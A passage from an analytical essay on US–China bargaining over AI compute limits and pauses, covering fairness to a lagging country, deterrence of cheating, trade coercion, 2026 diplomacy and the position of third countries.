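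Some anecdotal evidence supports his view of Beijing. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Townhall, recounts a conversation in which its writer reminded a Chinese counterpart that the Americans and Soviets had needed more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark proves little, but it suggests how a country that is behind might see an offer of arms control.

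Still, Friedman's two objections don't rule out every deal. In the first version of the example, the follower could get anything from 17% to 33%, which is neither parity nor a frozen gap. His argument is strongest when the follower expects to catch up anyway and the leader doesn't believe it. In that case, letting inspectors count each country's chips before the main negotiations could help by bringing the two sides' expectations closer together.

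He would start with much smaller steps, such as hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He also suggests conditional relief from export controls. This approach would suit a cautious leader, because the leader could stop after any step. It would be worth less to a follower, because the leader could take back the chips or the access just as easily.

### Who decides what is allowed?

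Another critic of Plan A objected that it explains in great detail how to make compute visible, but has almost no procedure for deciding how countries may use it. In the scenario, countries forbid a training method if most of them consider it unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. If they can't agree, the main remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each superpower can destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own as a result. A government would want to know how to settle an ordinary dispute before accepting that.

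The critic suspected that the gap was deliberate. A procedure that the United States liked would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. With only two members, every disagreement could end in a tie, and neither superpower would want to give another country the deciding vote.

One author replied that he and his co-authors had debated how much structure to include, and invited the critic to propose something better. He argued that even loose bargaining under full transparency would improve on the present race. He also conceded that a country that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the leader does.

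I think the reply is a reasonable defence of transparency, but it doesn't help much with fairness. If bargaining power decides the limit, the limit will tend to suit whoever has the most chips, and a follower couldn't expect an equal say in whether it may catch up until it had already done so.

### Policing near equals

Letting a follower catch up could also make cheating harder to deter. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a pause in which the follower starts six months behind and the gap stays fixed as long as both sides comply. If the follower secretly continues its research, it needs about 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader has those 12 months to notice and restart its own research. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a secret project could close the gap in less than six months. With the payoffs in the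 paper's example, after about 19 months the burden of the inspections needed to deter cheating would outweigh either country's gain from the pause.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start. In the example, neither country would pay for that, so the pause could not begin. The pause could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

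Giving the follower more power, by contrast, can make the pause last longer. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over AI, whether they compete openly or keep to the pause. If the follower expects only 40%, it has less to lose by cheating, and the pause can last three months instead of 19. If it expects 55%, the pause can last almost 26 months. These numbers come from invented payoffs, but the contrast makes sense. A leader that wanted the pause to last might do better to offer votes and income early and increase the follower's chip allowance slowly, as inspections became cheaper.

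### Does consent under pressure count?

In October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown, Goldstein and Salib proposed a way to get China to agree to one. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they think the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade with it. They want a "mutual deal", which suggests limits on both countries.

A threat like that makes refusal worse without making the deal any better. The follower that expected parity would accept no less than 42%, but if it believed that a trade cut-off would reduce its expected share to 30%, it would accept 25%. Added to the leader's 67%, that comes to about 92%, which leaves room for a deal. The follower might then sign for 30%, which it would have rejected before the threat.

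The follower's signature would not answer the fairness objection. We usually take consent as some evidence that terms are fair, because a country that disliked them could have refused. That evidence is much weaker when the other side has made refusing more damaging. The follower's consent would show only that it preferred the deal to losing the trade.

Pressure doesn't make a fair limit unfair. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions also pushed countries to join, but few people would call the result unjust, since everyone eventually faced the same ban and poorer members got time and money to comply. A reasonable test is whether the terms would be fair if nobody had made a threat. America could reasonably defend threatening China to secure a limit that America had to obey and China was allowed to reach, because a country that trains dangerous AI puts everyone at risk. That defence would not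 cover a threat meant to make America's lead permanent.

It isn't clear that the threat would work. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China now depends less on the American market and has shown it is willing to withhold critical minerals and magnets. China could restrict trade too. In principle, restrictions by both countries would make a deal more attractive to each by worsening its alternatives. But a trade war would be a bad time to ask either country to open its data centres to the other's inspectors.

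### Where the governments stood in late 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI several times in 2026, but apparently agreed on nothing that would limit anyone's compute. *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* (Atkinson, 2026) reports that Trump left their Beijing summit in May without any officially announced agreements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named two risks that needed the presidents' attention, runaway AI and the use of AI as a weapon.

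By September, American proposals were modest. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes an American suggestion that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a moratorium, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Two weeks later, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but saw a chance to cooperate on the most dangerous risks.

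That was roughly what happened. After a September summit, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump travelled to China again on 18 November (McFaul, *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, 2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. This would extend a promise from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Such promises did not weaken either country's position in AI, which probably made them easier to agree on.

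Bessent rejected a pause because of what he predicted China would do, and that reason would not rule out a pause that both countries kept. The Center for American Progress saw some hope in this, since Chinese cooperation might change his mind. It also found that the United States already met much of one of China's conditions for talks, which is that safety rules bind American companies too. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028.

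Other Americans would object even if China cooperated. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) titled their paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Atkinson would judge every economic and technology deal by whether it strengthens or weakens China's most important industries, especially relative to America's. A deal that gave Chinese companies American algorithms would fail that test, no matter how much it reduced the risk of disaster.

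American opinion was not settled, though. In November, Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) described a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco that perhaps somebody should pace AI, along with widespread confusion about what that would mean. Leicht expected the government to try it fairly soon. Plan A, by Lifland and colleagues, presents a scenario in which the international deal comes before serious American regulation, but by August they thought it might be better to start with American regulation and expand from there.

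*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei also supports a pause in frontier development only if it is part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. In September he had asked for a slowdown among democracies first, with chip controls on China. A freeze that included China would meet Bessent's objection, but China's answer would depend on what the freeze covered.

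If every country had to stop where it was, China would stay about six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. If instead nobody could go beyond the best existing American model, China could keep working until it matched that model, which might take about a year if copying became harder as the gap closed. Both rules are verifiable freezes that include China. An American government might find the second tolerable because it would let China catch up in model quality but not in chips.

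The forum writer alesziegler tentatively expects something similar. Neither superpower is likely to accept a subordinate position, so the choice is probably between a continuing race and the same cap for both.

### What would be left for everyone else?

A ceiling that is the same for the United States and China could still be very unequal for other countries. If the two governments set it at the level of their own best models, India would face a limit they chose only after reaching it. They would also have a reason to keep India from reaching the frontier, because each new country there would make cheating harder to detect.

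Suppose in the earlier example the leader expects 75% of future power, the follower 20%, and all other countries together 5%. The two leading countries could divide all of it between them and leave the others with nothing, since no other country has to sign. The others would still gain from the lower risk of disaster, and might prefer the deal to a race for that reason alone. They would need only about 4% to be no worse off in power, so the two leading countries would not be forced to leave them with nothing.

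Plan A would be better for them than that in some ways. Published algorithms would help Brazil as well as China, and one of its authors defends the plan partly because companies in more countries would have frontier AI. But the plan would also ban new open models above a certain level of ability, which would hurt the poorer countries that depend on them. The same author says the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. Negotiators who cared about followers could therefore start by dropping the ban, though they would need some other protection against misuse.

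Several middle powers could refuse to cooperate. Friedman criticises the plan for treating Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union as side issues, despite their leverage over the chip supply. They would demand exemptions, security guarantees or access to technology in return for cooperating. The plan would also put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each superpower could more easily destroy the other's chips. Canada and Mongolia might want a lot in return for hosting these targets.

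Most developing countries have nothing comparable to withhold. If votes depend on bargaining power, Kenya and Fiji will have almost no votes. Their best opportunity may come from the superpowers' distrust of each other. Two rivals that can't agree on whether a training run is dangerous need inspectors and judges both can accept, and countries with no frontier AI companies could supply them. In return, those countries could ask for reliable access to AI and a vote on any later change to the limit.
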